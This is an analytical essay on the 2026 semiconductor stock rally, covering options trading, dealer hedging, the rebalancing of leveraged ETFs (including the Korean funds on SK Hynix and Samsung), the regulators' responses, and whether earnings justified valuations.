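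Premium more than doubled between April and May 2026, and rising share prices and volatility can account for only part of such a fast increase. Growth in the wider market was much slower. Investors of all kinds traded 25.5% more contracts on individual shares in May than a year earlier, according to OCC (2026), the clearing house for US listed options. The last few months of Cembalest's chart are therefore better evidence of exuberance than its overall climb since 2020.

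In June, premium on the platform rose again, to a record $1.9 billion a day. Citadel Securities attributed the increase mainly to put buying, while Rubner noted that about 75% of the activity was in calls. Both can be right if calls still made up most of the trading but puts supplied most of the growth. Chip investors had started to buy protection, or to bet on a fall, in the month the SOX peaked.

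### How dealers' hedging moves share prices

Dealers who trade options with the public try not to bet on the share price. A dealer who has sold a call loses money on it if the share price rises, and buys some of the shares to offset that loss. The dealer needs more shares as the price rises, because the call becomes more likely to pay out. The table uses the standard Black-Scholes formula to calculate this hedge for one contract on the $100 stock, with a month to expiry and a sudden price change.

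| Share price | Shares the dealer needs after selling a call | Dealer's trade after selling a call | Dealer's trade after buying a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 34 | Sells 20 | Buys 20 |
| $100 | 54 | None | None |
| $110 | 71 | Buys 17 | Sells 17 |

Dealers who have sold options, whether calls or puts, buy the stock as its price rises and sell it as the price falls, which amplifies both moves. Traders call this position "short gamma". Dealers who have bought options from customers do the reverse, and this "long gamma" position damps price moves.

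Rubner (2026), in *Flow Fragility*, described the market as heavily long gamma for much of April and May, particularly in chip and large technology stocks. If Rubner was right, dealers' hedging slowed the spring rally in chip shares during some of its steepest weeks, although the data on retail call buying might suggest that dealers were amplifying it. Other customers must then have been selling dealers more options than retail investors were buying. Many shareholders, for example, sell calls on shares they own to earn the premium.

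That restraint was probably weakening by the middle of May. The options exchange operator Cboe reported in *Week of 5/11/2026* (2026) that call selling had fallen from 24% to 17% of retail investors' new positions in technology stocks. A large batch of options then expired, including about a quarter of all outstanding options on the VanEck fund. Micron had the biggest expiry of any single stock, covering about $59 billion of shares. Rubner warned that the market might lose part of its buffer. The SOX swung violently in June, but there were other reasons for that, including hedge funds' risk limits and leveraged ETFs.

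Roberts, who edits the Bull Bear Report, a market newsletter, blamed the swings on market "plumbing", including dealers who hedge same-day options near the close by buying after prices rise and selling after they fall. Hedges for these options do need bigger adjustments. A dealer who has sold a call with one day left must buy about 17 more shares after a 2% rise, as many as for the one-month call after a 10% rise. Roberts supported the argument with the volume of same-day options, which made up about 59% of trading in S&P 500 index options in 2025. High volume makes hedging more important, but it doesn't show whether dealers are net buyers or sellers of options, which determines whether their hedging amplifies or damps price moves.

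Call buying had a clearer effect on the price of options. Expected volatility usually falls when share prices rise, because investors become less worried. In May 2026 it rose on most of the days when the Nasdaq-100, an index of large and mostly technology-related companies, gained. Citadel Securities first put the proportion at 82% and later at nearly 70%, compared with a long-run average of about 21%. Becher and Weiss thought retail demand for calls had helped to cause this. If so, the buying raised the premium in Cembalest's chart by increasing both the number of contracts and the price of each.

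### Why puts became cheap relative to calls

Cembalest's other options signal was the collapse in put/call premiums, presumably the price of puts relative to calls. Investors normally pay extra for puts with strike prices well below the share price because these puts insure against a crash. To compare options with different strike prices, traders convert each premium into an implied volatility, the volatility that would justify that premium. These puts usually have higher implied volatilities than calls with strike prices well above the share price, and the gap is called skew.

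By May 18, one-month skew was the flattest in over a year, according to Rubner, who saw this as typical of euphoric markets. Call pricing was more unusual. By the end of May, 55% of S&P 500 companies had higher implied volatilities on calls that would pay out only after a large gain than on calls at the current share price. Rubner found that this was the highest proportion in more than a decade. Cboe's *Week of 5/18/2026* (2026) found the same pattern in a third of the 100 largest companies and called it historically very rare.

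The price of puts relative to calls can fall just because calls become more expensive. If both cost $4 and buyers push the call up to $8, the ratio halves although the put still costs $4. Rubner thought demand for protection had also collapsed, but Cboe reported the same week that demand for protection on the index had increased. Evidently some investors were buying insurance against a general fall while others, or even the same ones, bet on individual companies.

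Protection on chip stocks was also expensive in absolute terms. An investor who paid $8.30 each month to insure the $100 share would spend about the share's full price in a year, before any payouts. On May 18, Rubner recommended adding hedges, which then looked cheap relative to calls. A one-month put bought that day expired before the SOX peaked on June 22, so an investor who followed a correct warning could still have lost the whole premium.

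### Retail buying and calmer surveys

Individual US investors were selling shortly before the rally began. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Sees Retail Exodus Setting Stage for S&P Run* (2026) reported on April 7 that they had become net sellers of both shares and options on Citadel Securities' platform the week before, which had happened only 18 times since January 2020. Rubner took this as a sign that shares might soon rebound, and they did.

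Individual investors then bought into the rally. In *Retail-driven momentum and short squeeze dynamics remain a dominant force*, Kawa relayed Rubner's finding that one week's net buying was larger than in 98% of weeks since 2019. In *US Chip Stocks Surge 60% in Six Weeks*, Kang reported that Morgan Stanley's data showed in early May that retail investors had bought technology shares at their fastest pace in a year, mainly in memory-chip and hardware companies. MEMX's *Retail Active in AI Infrastructure; Growth in Zero-Day Options Volume* (2026) listed Intel, Nvidia and AMD as the leading names in retail trading on that exchange in May, with Micron and Sandisk also prominent.

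On June 12, ten days before the SOX peaked, retail net buying at Citadel Securities beat its previous daily record by 50%. That figure covers shares in every industry, though, and retail investors were also keen on space companies around the time of SpaceX's listing.

Surveys gave mixed evidence of exuberance. *Has Stock Market Exuberance Become Irrational?* (Buchbinder and Booe, 2026) cited the American Association of Individual Investors' weekly poll, in which 44.9% of respondents were bullish on June 25. The four-week average was 38.2%, barely above the long-run average of 37.5% and far below the early-2000 peak of about 75%. In May, however, the Conference Board, a business research group, found that the percentage of consumers expecting share prices to rise exceeded the percentage expecting them to fall by 30 points, a wider margin than in 98% of readings over 30 years.

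These surveys ask about the stock market in general, so someone with doubts about the market could still have bet heavily on Micron. Buchbinder and Booe gave more weight to how investors had positioned their money. They used an index from the research firm Vanda that combines the positions of hedge funds, mutual funds, retail traders and others. It had fallen from +2, a level they considered stretched, to +0.93 in the three weeks to June 25. Investors had become less exposed to US shares by then, although the SOX had set its record only three days earlier. They concluded that the market had pockets of exuberance but was not irrationally exuberant overall.

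### Losses on options, and what individuals did as prices fell

Retail option buyers tend to lose money even when share prices aren't falling. *Losing is Optional* (de Silva, Smith and So, 2022) examined US retail purchases of options around earnings announcements. Individuals overpaid for the volatility that followed, lost more to wide bid-ask spreads, and reacted slowly to the news. Their losses averaged 5% to 9%, and 10% to 14% around announcements with the highest expected volatility. The second range is more relevant to chip stocks, which had very high expected volatility in 2026. But the study covers trades around earnings, and its percentages may not apply to same-day options or to weeks when prices swing more than buyers expected.

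June 2026 may have been such a period. Citadel Securities called it the most profitable month on record for chip options on its platform, with customers collecting about $76 million a day. That figure seems to be what customers received from selling options minus what they spent on new ones. If so, it leaves out the cost of options they bought in earlier months and is not a true measure of profit.

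In July, when the SOX had its worst month on record, individuals kept trading options but became more defensive. *Traders on Defense* (Becher and Weiss, 2026) reported that the number of contracts fell only 1% from June, while the number of puts traded was more than twice the monthly average. Index and ETF options made up a record 62% of contracts. Premium fell by about a fifth, to $5.4 billion a day, so premium alone would exaggerate the decline in trading. *Week of 7/27/2026* (Xu, 2026), another Cboe report, described individuals in its headline as still bullish on hyperscalers ahead of those companies' results.

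Individual investors also bought during the November falls, though less steadily. International Business Times' *Retail Investors Dumped Stocks As Wall Street Crashed* (2026) reported that they sold through most of a rout early in the month, then bought more than $100 million of shares in the last ten minutes of trading. Over three trading days that month, they bought about $1.6 billion of Nvidia shares, according to Hedgeweek's *Retail investors pour $1.6bn into Nvidia despite AI selloff*. Nvidia is worth trillions of dollars, so these purchases could have done little to support its price.

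Some of these buyers soon gave up. Kawa (2026) reported in *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026* that on November 20, customers of the broker Robinhood had their largest day of net selling in individual stocks in 2026 up to then. They had been buying heavily the day before.

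## Leveraged funds that buy rises and sell falls

Leveraged ETFs always buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, whereas option dealers sometimes amplify price moves and sometimes damp them. Anyone who knows a leveraged ETF's size can estimate its trade before the fund makes it.

A fund with $10 billion of assets that aims to double the daily return of a chip index needs $20 billion of exposure, meaning it gains or loses as much as someone who owns $20 billion of the shares. If the index rises 5%, the fund gains $1 billion. It then has $11 billion of assets and needs $22 billion of exposure for the next day, but its exposure has grown only to $21 billion, so it must buy another $1 billion. If the index falls 5%, the fund has $9 billion of assets and needs $18 billion of exposure. It still has $19 billion, so it must sell $1 billion.

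For a fund that starts the day with assets $A$ and has a multiple $L$, an index return of $r$ requires a trade of

$$\underbrace{LA(1+Lr)}_{\text{exposure needed}} - \underbrace{LA(1+r)}_{\text{exposure held}} = L(L-1)\,A\,r$$

Inverse funds have a negative multiple and gain when the index falls. Like ordinary leveraged funds, they buy after rises and sell after falls, because $L(L-1)$ is positive for negative multiples too, as Cheng and Madhavan showed in *The Dynamics of Leveraged and Inverse Exchange-Traded Funds* (2009). After a 5% rise, a $10 billion fund with a multiple of −2 has lost $1 billion and needs a short position of only $18 billion. Its existing short position has grown to $21 billion, so it must buy back $3 billion of shares.

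| Multiple | Assets after a 5% rise | Exposure needed | Exposure held | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $11.5 billion | $34.5 billion | $31.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2 | $11 billion | $22 billion | $21 billion | $1 billion |
| −1 | $9.5 billion | −$9.5 billion | −$10.5 billion | $1 billion |
| −2 | $9 billion | −$18 billion | −$21 billion | $3 billion |

Many leveraged funds own few of the shares they track. Instead, they sign a total return swap with a bank, which agrees to pay them the return on the shares. The bank protects itself by holding the shares, and it buys or sells some whenever the fund changes the size of the swap. It usually trades near the close because the size of the trade depends on the closing price.

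### Why price swings cost these funds money

If an index at 100 rises 10% one day and falls 10% the next, it ends at 99. A fund that doubles the index's daily return goes from $100 to $120 and then to $96. Twice the index's loss would have left it with $98. The other $2 of loss comes from rebalancing, because the fund bought $20 of extra exposure after the rise and lost 10% of it the next day.

Over longer periods, ignoring fees and interest, Cheng and Madhavan's formula for the fund's value is

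$$\frac{A_T}{A_0} = \left(\frac{S_T}{S_0}\right)^{L} e^{-\frac{1}{2}L(L-1)\,\sigma^2 T}$$

where $S$ is the level of the index, $\sigma$ is its annual volatility and $T$ is the time in years. The last factor is the loss from volatility. If the index ends the year where it began, a doubled fund loses 22% at a volatility of 50%, and 63% at a volatility of 100%.

In a steady rise, a leveraged fund returns more than its stated multiple of the index's total gain. Two successive gains of 10% lift the index by 21% and a twofold leveraged fund by 44%, rather than 42%. Investors who owned these funds during the spring rally therefore had little reason to worry about volatility.

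Rebalancing can also increase the loss by moving the closing price. *Measuring Longer-Horizon Leveraged ETF Performance* (2026) compares two paths for a share that starts at $100 and ends the second day at $112. The share closes the first day at $110 on one path and at $111 on the other, where a fund's buying has pushed it higher. A fund that doubles the share's daily return turns $100 into $124.36 on the first path and $124.20 on the second, although the share price never falls on either.

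### JPMorgan's two charts

The first of Cembalest's two charts on leveraged funds shows their total assets over five years. By late June 2026 the total was close to $190 billion, according to Funds Society, an investment news site. One fund that aims to return twice the daily move in Micron's shares held almost $8 billion.

Total assets are only a rough guide to how much the funds must trade, because a triple-leveraged fund trades three times as much as a double-leveraged fund of the same size. Assets also grow when prices rise, even without new investment, so a rally increases the selling that would follow a fall.

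The second chart, with data from Morgan Stanley, shows how many billions of dollars of shares chip-linked funds worldwide would trade for every 1% move in the S&P 500. It covers doubled single-stock funds and tripled index funds. The figures are "beta-adjusted"; beta is how far a share typically moves when the market moves 1%. With a beta of 2.5, chip shares would move 2.5% for every 1% move in the S&P 500, and $40 billion of tripled chip funds would have to trade $6 billion of shares.

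The fivefold increase since early 2024 could therefore have several causes. For example, the estimate would rise fivefold if fund assets tripled and beta rose by two-thirds. The chart also understates selling on days when chip shares fall much further than their beta implies. If chip shares fell 10% while the S&P 500 barely moved, the funds would have to sell heavily, but the chart would show almost no trading.

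For leveraged ETFs more broadly, Nomura estimated about $9 billion of trading for every 1% market move, according to Marcus Today's *The hidden danger of leveraged ETFs*. Cheng and Madhavan's figure for US share funds in early 2009 was $787 million. The estimates may not cover the same types of fund. US share prices also rose roughly tenfold between the two estimates, so total rebalancing may hardly have grown relative to the value of the market. The greater change was its growing concentration in chip stocks.

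AMRO, a regional organization that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, put US rebalancing at about $50 billion a day in 2026, or nearly 1.6% of trading in S&P 500 futures. The dollar figure is hard to reconcile with Nomura's, under which the market would have to move more than 5% every day to produce that much rebalancing. AMRO's figure may describe unusually volatile days.

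Even a small share of a day's trading can matter if it arrives all at once. Cheng and Madhavan calculated that after a 1% move, rebalancing would have made up 16.8% of the orders to trade at the closing price, rising to half after a 5% move.

### The funds on Samsung and SK Hynix

Rebalancing is most concentrated when a fund tracks a single stock. In October 2025, CSOP, a Hong Kong fund manager, listed a fund that doubles SK Hynix's daily return. By late June 2026 it held $16 billion, according to Funds Society, and was the largest fund of its type in the world.

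South Korea began allowing single-stock leveraged funds partly because officials worried that Koreans would increasingly buy foreign ones with weaker investor protection. The Financial Services Commission, the country's main financial regulator, gave this reason in *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (2026). Officials also wanted to draw individual investors back from US markets and support the won. In June the Financial Supervisory Service, which supervises financial firms, admitted that the approvals had been "prepared hastily", according to The Standard's *What are leveraged ETFs and how are they driving the AI rally*.

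Korea limited these funds to companies that made up at least 10% of the market's value and 5% of its trading volume, Digital Today reported. Only Samsung and SK Hynix qualified. Large companies' shares are easier to trade, which should reduce the effect of rebalancing. But because the two companies dominate the KOSPI, any swing the funds caused would move the whole index.

On May 27, the Korea Exchange listed sixteen funds, fourteen leveraged and two inverse. Together with two similar exchange-traded notes, they had a planned size of 4.3 trillion won (about $2.9 billion), according to Asia Economy's *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix 2X*. By June 19, individuals had bought a net 8.2 trillion won of the leveraged funds and 0.3 trillion won of the inverse ones, according to figures from Jang Geun-hyuk, a researcher at the Korea Capital Market Institute, cited in *Retail Investors Pour 8 Trillion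 Won into Semiconductor 2x ETFs* (Park, 2026). The leveraged funds' assets had by then reached 14.4 trillion won. Much of the growth came from rising prices, which accounted for about 3.6 trillion of the 4.3 trillion won that the SK Hynix funds gained between June 10 and June 19.

Investors traded 212 trillion won of the new products in their first month, as UBS noted. Financial News (2026) reported that the average fund's daily trading volume was 126.9% of its units, compared with 42.7% for all Korean ETFs, so most of these investors were probably short-term traders. This turnover is a poor measure of pressure on the chip makers' shares, because one investor can sell a fund unit to another without anyone trading the underlying stock.

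In *Preying on Leveraged ETFs*, Zhao (2026) estimated the funds' rebalancing trades. On June 5, SK Hynix shares fell 9.9%. Leveraged products on the stock held 21.5 trillion won worldwide, so they had to sell about 4.3 trillion won of exposure, equal to 0.3% of the company's market value but 36% of its average daily trading. They had to do most of this selling near the close, a period that normally accounts for about a tenth of the day's trading. Over the nine weeks after the launch, required rebalancing averaged 22.4% of trading in SK Hynix and reached 50.4% on the busiest day.

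Jang's estimate for SK Hynix was much lower, at 2.1% of daily trading, but it covered only the Korean funds' share trades. On June 19 these funds bought about as much exposure through futures as through shares. Including foreign funds, mainly CSOP's, total assets linked to SK Hynix peaked at 37.5 trillion won, about four times what the Korean funds held that day. Doubling Jang's figure to include futures and quadrupling the result to include foreign funds gives about 17%, much closer to Zhao's average. July's larger price swings could explain the remaining difference.

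Zhao's percentage somewhat overstates the direct pressure on SK Hynix shares, because it compares trades in both shares and futures with trading in shares alone. But traders who profit from price gaps between the two markets pass much of the pressure from one to the other, so Jang's figure understates the funds' influence.

By July 8, all sixteen Korean funds were below their listing price, and the worst had lost 43%. The sixteen included two inverse funds, which are designed to gain when the shares fall. Ordinary and inverse funds on the same stock can both lose over the same period only because of volatility and costs.

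CSOP's fund lost more than 75% in under a month, according to Market Matters' *Semiconductors*. Zhao calculated that 10,000 won put into a Korean 2x leveraged SK Hynix fund at launch was worth 4,790 won by the end of July, while the same investment in a Samsung fund was worth 5,971 won. Individuals held about 92% of the Korean funds, so they took most of the losses. Cha reported in *South Korea to halt new listings of single stock leveraged ETFs* that many had kept buying as prices fell.

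### Whether rebalancing moves prices

Cheng and Madhavan tested the effect on the S&P 500 from January 2006 to April 2009. After allowing for the whole day's return, they found that each $1 billion of rebalancing added 0.54 percentage points to the return in the last hour. One weakness of the test is that they calculated rebalancing from the day's return, the same factor they were trying to separate it from. The funds were also largest during the financial crisis, when the last hour was volatile for many other reasons. Both researchers worked for Barclays Global Investors, which sold ordinary ETFs that competed with leveraged ones.

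*Are Leveraged and Inverse ETFs the New Portfolio Insurers?* (Tuzun, 2013) also found that the funds added to volatility. Tuzun, a Federal Reserve economist, compared them with portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares as prices fell, which contributed to the crash of October 1987.

Ivan Ivanov and Stephen Lenkey replied in a Federal Reserve working paper, *Are Concerns About Leveraged ETFs Overblown?* (2014), that the standard formula assumes no money enters or leaves the fund. Suppose the index rises 5%, which lifts the $10 billion double-leveraged fund to $11 billion, and investors then withdraw $500 million. The fund now has $10.5 billion of assets and needs $21 billion of exposure, which it already has. It no longer needs to buy $1 billion of exposure, although investors withdrew less than 5% of its assets. Similarly, $500 million of new money after a 5% fall in the index would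 remove the need to sell.

Ivanov and Lenkey (2018), in *Do leveraged ETFs really amplify late-day returns and volatility?*, found that such flows greatly reduced rebalancing by US share funds from 2006 to 2014, even during severe market stress. Lenkey later surveyed the research and concluded that the effects on prices were too small to matter economically and that many of the studies finding them had serious methodological errors. Lenkey is a participant in the dispute, but the weakness in Cheng and Madhavan's test supports the criticism.

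Evidence from South Korea has long been less reassuring. In 2020, the Bank of Korea found that index volatility rose as leveraged funds grew, according to Kim's *The Bank of Korea Says "Leverage ETFs Increased Stock Index Volatility"*. That might only mean that volatile markets attract people who want leverage. The Star's *BoK warns of risks from single-stock leveraged ETFs* (July 2026) reported the central bank's concern that rebalancing and withdrawals could worsen price swings in a correction.

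Jang thought it was too early to blame the new funds. SK Hynix's volatility rose from 90% to 101% after the launch, but Micron's rose from 85% to 126% and the SOX's from 46% to 75%. The comparison with Micron is imperfect because leveraged funds tracked its shares too. Individual investors also bought more of the new funds when prices fell, which should have offset some of the rebalancing, as Ivanov and Lenkey argued.

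Zhao's study covers a longer period and has a more convincing test, which measures how Samsung and SK Hynix shares responded to US market news that arrived before Korean trading opened. If a share price reflects news correctly, the first day's response should last. After the launch, about 75% of it disappeared by the next day's close. Zhao found no comparable reversal in the same two stocks before the launch, in other Korean stocks, or in eight US stocks with leveraged funds of their own, including Nvidia and AMD.

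Zhao argues that traders bought early on days of good news because they knew the funds would have to buy at the close. Their buying raised the price, which increased the amount the funds had to buy. The traders then sold to the funds, and the price fell back over the next day. On days of bad news they did the reverse. No trader needed to manipulate the market or cooperate with the others.

The strength of this feedback depends on how far prices move when the funds trade. Let $\ell$ be the further price change, in percent, caused by the rebalancing that a 1% move requires. That further change requires more rebalancing, and so on, so if no other traders stepped in, the total move would be

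$$1 + \ell + \ell^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\ell}$$

Cheng and Madhavan's model contains much the same multiplier. With $\ell$ at 0.05, a 1% move becomes about 1.05%, an increase that would be hard to detect. With $\ell$ at 0.5, it becomes 2%. Zhao estimated $\ell$ at 0.03 to 0.10 for nearly all the US stocks in the study, 0.25 for Samsung and 0.51 for SK Hynix. Both sides of the older dispute could therefore be partly right. Leveraged funds may do little harm when they are small relative to trading in a stock, but may be destabilizing when they are as large as those on SK Hynix.

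Zhao estimated that SK Hynix's annualized volatility over the nine weeks would have been 100% without the feedback, instead of 136.7%. Zhao also found no significant link between a fund's return and the money entering or leaving it on the same day, so the offset that Ivanov and Lenkey described was probably weak. An investor in a 2x SK Hynix fund lost 5,210 won on each 10,000 won invested, and the feedback accounted for about 1,760 won of that loss.

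Even so, rebalancing explains little of the July decline. SK Hynix shares fell 50.1% from peak to trough, and Zhao's model estimates that they would have fallen 43.5% to 49.2% without the feedback. The funds did make prices swing much more from day to day.

These estimates come from a preliminary paper about two stocks over nine unusual weeks, and they depend on its model of how traders behave. When Zhao compared Samsung and SK Hynix with other Korean technology stocks, the estimated increase in volatility was only 18%, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The reversal after overnight news is stronger evidence, because it appeared only where the funds were very large.

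The results support Cembalest's description of how leveraged funds amplify price moves, but mainly for Korea. Morgan Stanley's chart adds up funds around the world, so it doesn't show the difference between SK Hynix and a stock like Nvidia. It is also dated May 2026, so it probably leaves out the Korean funds that began trading on May 27.

### Limits on investors, timing and leverage

Korea first tried to reduce demand for the funds. On July 16 the Financial Services Commission suspended new listings and banned advertising for existing funds. It raised the deposit required of individual buyers from 10 million won, which could include other securities, to 30 million won (about $20,000) in cash. It also increased compulsory training from two hours to three and planned to raise the minimum purchase from one unit to twenty.

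As prices kept falling, the FSC brought the cash deposit rule forward to July 31 (*FSC Announces Early Implementation of Strengthened Deposit Requirement for Single-Stock Leveraged Products*, 2026). From August 19, new investors also had to practice on a trading simulator for at least an hour a day on five days.

Trading in the funds fell from 12.4 trillion won on July 30 to 0.7 trillion on August 11, according to the commission's *Strengthened Investor Protection Measures to Take Effect from August 19* (2026). Investors withdrew a net 1.4 trillion won between August 4 and August 10. The trading figures may exaggerate the drop, because some people probably rushed to buy on July 30, the last day before the cash rule.

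The Korea Exchange halts trading when the KOSPI falls 8%. Zhao counted seven such halts between June 8 and July 29, and none in the next four weeks. This is consistent with the view that the funds had made the market more volatile, but other causes of the July selling had also eased. Restricting the funds did not prevent later falls, such as the KOSPI's 11% drop over two days in November.

At the regulator's request, fund managers also agreed at the end of July to spread rebalancing through the day and after the close, as Asia Economy reported in *Financial Investment Industry Launches Voluntary Measures for Stable Single-Stock Leverage*. AMRO recommended the same approach, which would avoid one very large order at the close but increased volatility in Zhao's simulations. Traders can already estimate from overnight news roughly what the funds will have to do, so they can buy or sell at the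 opening regardless of when the funds trade.

Zhao suggested splitting the trade instead, with one order at the opening for the overnight price change and another at the close for the rest of the day's move. In the simulations, this cut investors' losses from the feedback by nearly half. No regulator had tested this approach, and the result depends on the same model as Zhao's other estimates.

On July 24, Hong Kong's regulator introduced a variable-leverage framework to ease pressure on the swaps, futures and options markets that the funds rely on (Srinivasan, 2026, *SFC enhances regulatory framework for daily leveraged and inverse products*). Managers can now reduce the size of their funds' trades by choosing a multiple below the advertised maximum each day. The main SK Hynix fund changed its description from "double leveraged" to "at most double leveraged".

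A fund with $100 of assets that starts the day at 1.8 times leverage has $180 of exposure. If the stock falls 10%, the fund has $162 of exposure and $82 of assets, a multiple of 1.98. This is still under the maximum of two, so the fund doesn't have to sell. A fund that started at two times would have to sell $20. The lower multiple only helps if the manager chooses it before the fall, and investors who wanted twice the stock's daily return get less than that on days when it rises.

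## Earnings, supply and valuation: the case that prices were justified

Margin loans and leveraged funds can move a chip maker's share price, but they don't change what the company earns from selling chips. Those earnings were growing very fast in 2026, and colleagues in Cembalest's division saw this as a good reason to stay invested. A week before the warning, J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *The AI investment boom is reshaping stock market winners* (2026) put expected earnings growth for the year at 98% for US chip companies, more than five times the rate for the hyperscalers. Since January, analysts had raised their 2026 earnings forecasts by 22% for US chip companies and 89% for Asian ones.

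Despite the rally, US chip shares were cheaper relative to expected earnings than a year before. They traded at 22 times forward earnings, only one point above the S&P 500. In March 2000, the S&P 500's technology companies traded at roughly 50 times forward earnings, about twice the ratio for the whole index. J.P. Morgan Private Bank, which advises wealthy clients, argued that the 2026 market was not a bubble, pointing out that many technology companies of the earlier era were losing money.

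Micron's shares became 29% cheaper relative to its quarterly earnings over 12 months, even as their price rose to about 9.4 times its earlier level. The company earned $25.11 a share in the quarter that ended in May, according to Axios, 13 times the $1.91 it earned a year earlier.

Some stocks were far more expensive relative to earnings than the industry average. In May, Intel traded at 108 times forward earnings and the chip designer Arm at 122 times, according to Benzinga's *Intel Stock Bubble Warning*. Intel's ratio was close to that of Cisco, the network equipment maker, at the height of the dot-com boom.

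Two broader comparisons with past bubbles were also fairly reassuring. Goldman Sachs strategists found in early June that exuberance was rising but that several indicators were still below earlier extremes, according to a summary in Awesome Capital's *Signs of market exuberance are rising, but fall short of prior bubbles* (2026). Rothschild & Co (2026) thought takeovers and new listings were still modest for a market of this size, despite SpaceX's record share sale.

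### Scarce memory and the money to pay for it

Micron's profits grew mainly because memory was scarce. Vellante (2026) noted in *Micron's memory boom* that the company's prices for DRAM, the main working memory in computers, rose more than 60% in one quarter, while its memory shipments barely grew. If a chip costs $50 to make and sells for $100, a 60% price increase raises the profit from $50 to $110.

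High prices normally attract new supply, but a memory factory takes years to build. In late July, analysts generally expected no meaningful new supply until 2028, Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘A lot of panic around the AI investment’*. DRAM contracts for the third quarter were settling 20% to 30% higher, and Google and Meta had signed contracts that fixed prices and volumes for five years. JPMorgan's US chip analysts also saw strong demand. After a conference in May, Sur and Ramdhani (2026) reported in *TMC Conference Summary* that virtually every company's management had seen bookings continue to build. The two analysts kept recommending the shares.

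The biggest customers could also pay for most of their purchases with their own cash. J.P. Morgan Asset Management estimated that AI capital spending in 2026 would take 93% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, the money a business generates before it pays for investments such as data centers. By contrast, many of the telecom companies that built networks in the late 1990s borrowed heavily and went bankrupt when revenue disappointed.

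But the figure had been 33% in 2023, so the hyperscalers had used up nearly all their room to spend more without borrowing. Chase's *Top Market Takeaways*, a newsletter from JPMorgan's wealth managers, reported that Alphabet had its first quarter of negative free cash flow since going public, with capital spending exceeding operating cash flow.

JPMorgan's forecasts imply that the gap will widen. On June 24, a day or two after Cembalest's report came out, JPMorgan Global Research raised its estimate of worldwide AI capital spending through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. Estrada (2026) reported in *What bubble?* that, in this midyear outlook, JPMorgan expected hyperscalers to spend $650 billion in 2026 and more than $1.1 trillion in 2027, when their operating cash flow would exceed $900 billion. If both 2027 figures are about right, the hyperscalers will need roughly $200 billion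 from elsewhere that year.

Hyperscalers could pay for most of their 2026 spending from cash flow, but the wider build-out depended much more on lenders. The outlook expected debt to provide $4.1 trillion of the $5.5 trillion, or about 75%. Loans covered more than 85% of the cost of an average project.

Strong cloud sales could close some of the gap. A later edition of Chase's *Top Market Takeaways* reported that second-quarter cloud revenue at the three largest providers was 48% higher than a year earlier, and that their backlog of signed business was near $1.7 trillion. As old contracts expired, the providers could charge more and pay for new hardware out of AI revenue. But that depends on customers being able to honor their contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the backlog in Cembalest's June figures. They projected positive cash flow from 2028 at the earliest, and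 he considered those projections speculative.

### How one bank could hold both views

On the day of the midyear outlook, JPMorgan's equity strategists cited strong earnings estimates when they raised their year-end target for the S&P 500 from 7,600 to 7,800, about 6% above its level two days later. Ma (2026), in *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility*, also quoted their warning that crowded momentum trades faced a "high probability of a flash-crash", meaning a very sudden fall. The warning applied to popular recent winners, especially lower-quality and speculative companies, not to the whole index. Cembalest had much the same worry about crowding.

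JPMorgan's departments publish their own opinions. The wealth managers' midyear outlook, J.P. Morgan's *Promise and Pressure* (2026), includes a notice that its views may differ from other parts of the bank's and that readers should not regard it as a JPMorgan research report. Cembalest's podcast had a similar notice by the time of *Good luck with that* (2018).

The two views are also compatible. An analyst might think chip shares have a 75% chance of gaining 30% over the next year and a 25% chance of losing 40%. The average outcome is a 12.5% gain, so the analyst can reasonably recommend the shares. But a client who borrowed 60% of the purchase price would lose all the money they put in if the shares fell 40%. A strategist advising that client could accept the same odds and still warn about exuberance.

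Over the following months, Cembalest's caution served owners of chip shares better than his colleagues' optimism. J.P. Morgan Private Bank had written that "Investors won't get twitchy until earnings wobble", yet chip shares fell while earnings were still growing rapidly. On July 20, with the SOX about 20% below its high, a team led by JPMorgan strategist Mislav Matejka argued that the setback would not last, Eastmoney reported. The team expected second-quarter results to start the next rally and DRAM to stay scarce into 2028, according to a second Eastmoney article. By December 4 the index had fallen roughly another fifth.

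Korean brokers made a similar argument for the KOSPI. In early June, Hana Securities calculated that the index could reach 10,400 on forecast profits, with no increase in its price-to-earnings ratio, according to Hong (2026), in *Korea's semiconductor rally surpasses dot-com bubble gains at 798%*. The KOSPI closed at about half that level on December 4.

### Why chip shares can look cheapest near a peak

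A low price-to-earnings ratio can mislead in an industry whose profits rise and fall sharply. A share that costs $100 and earns $10 trades at 10 times earnings. If its earnings then halve to $5 and its price falls to $60, the ratio rises to 12, and an investor who bought at $100 because the ratio was low has lost 40%.

Chip makers have been through many such swings. Aasholm, an industry analyst, described a cycle of about four years, with a long climb followed by a sharp downturn of a few quarters. Revenue fell 30% to 40% in earlier busts, according to an assessment quoted by grefiti in *Chip Cycles & Book Notes From Chip War*, which also forecast that the next bust would be milder. Profit falls more than revenue because many costs stay the same. In the earlier example, if the chip's price drops from $160 back to $100, revenue falls 37.5% but profit falls 55%.

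Micron's last two downturns, both before the AI boom, show how misleading the ratio can be. Earnings are for the fiscal year under way on each date, and share prices are rounded.

| Date | Share price | Earnings per share | Price-to-earnings ratio | What the shares did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2018 | $62 | $11.51 | 5 | Fell by about half by late December |
| End of August 2020 | $45 | $2.37 | 19 | Roughly doubled by April 2021 |
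| Early January 2022 | $96 | $7.75 | 12 | Fell by almost half by late September |
| End of August 2023 | $70 | −$5.34 | None | More than doubled by June 2024 |

An investor would have done better to buy Micron at 19 times earnings, or while it was losing money, than at 5 times, which is the opposite of what a bargain hunter would expect. However, these dates are turning points that are obvious only in hindsight, and Micron's profits swing more than those of most chip companies.

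Orders can also overstate demand during a shortage. Hedge Fund Alpha explained that customers who expect to receive only part of what they request may ask for more than they need. If a company needs 100 chips but orders 200 and receives 100, its supplier has filled half the order, yet the company has all the chips it needs. In late November, Micron's customers were receiving about 50% of the DRAM they requested. Given how much prices had risen, that probably reflects a real shortage, but it doesn't show how large the shortage was.

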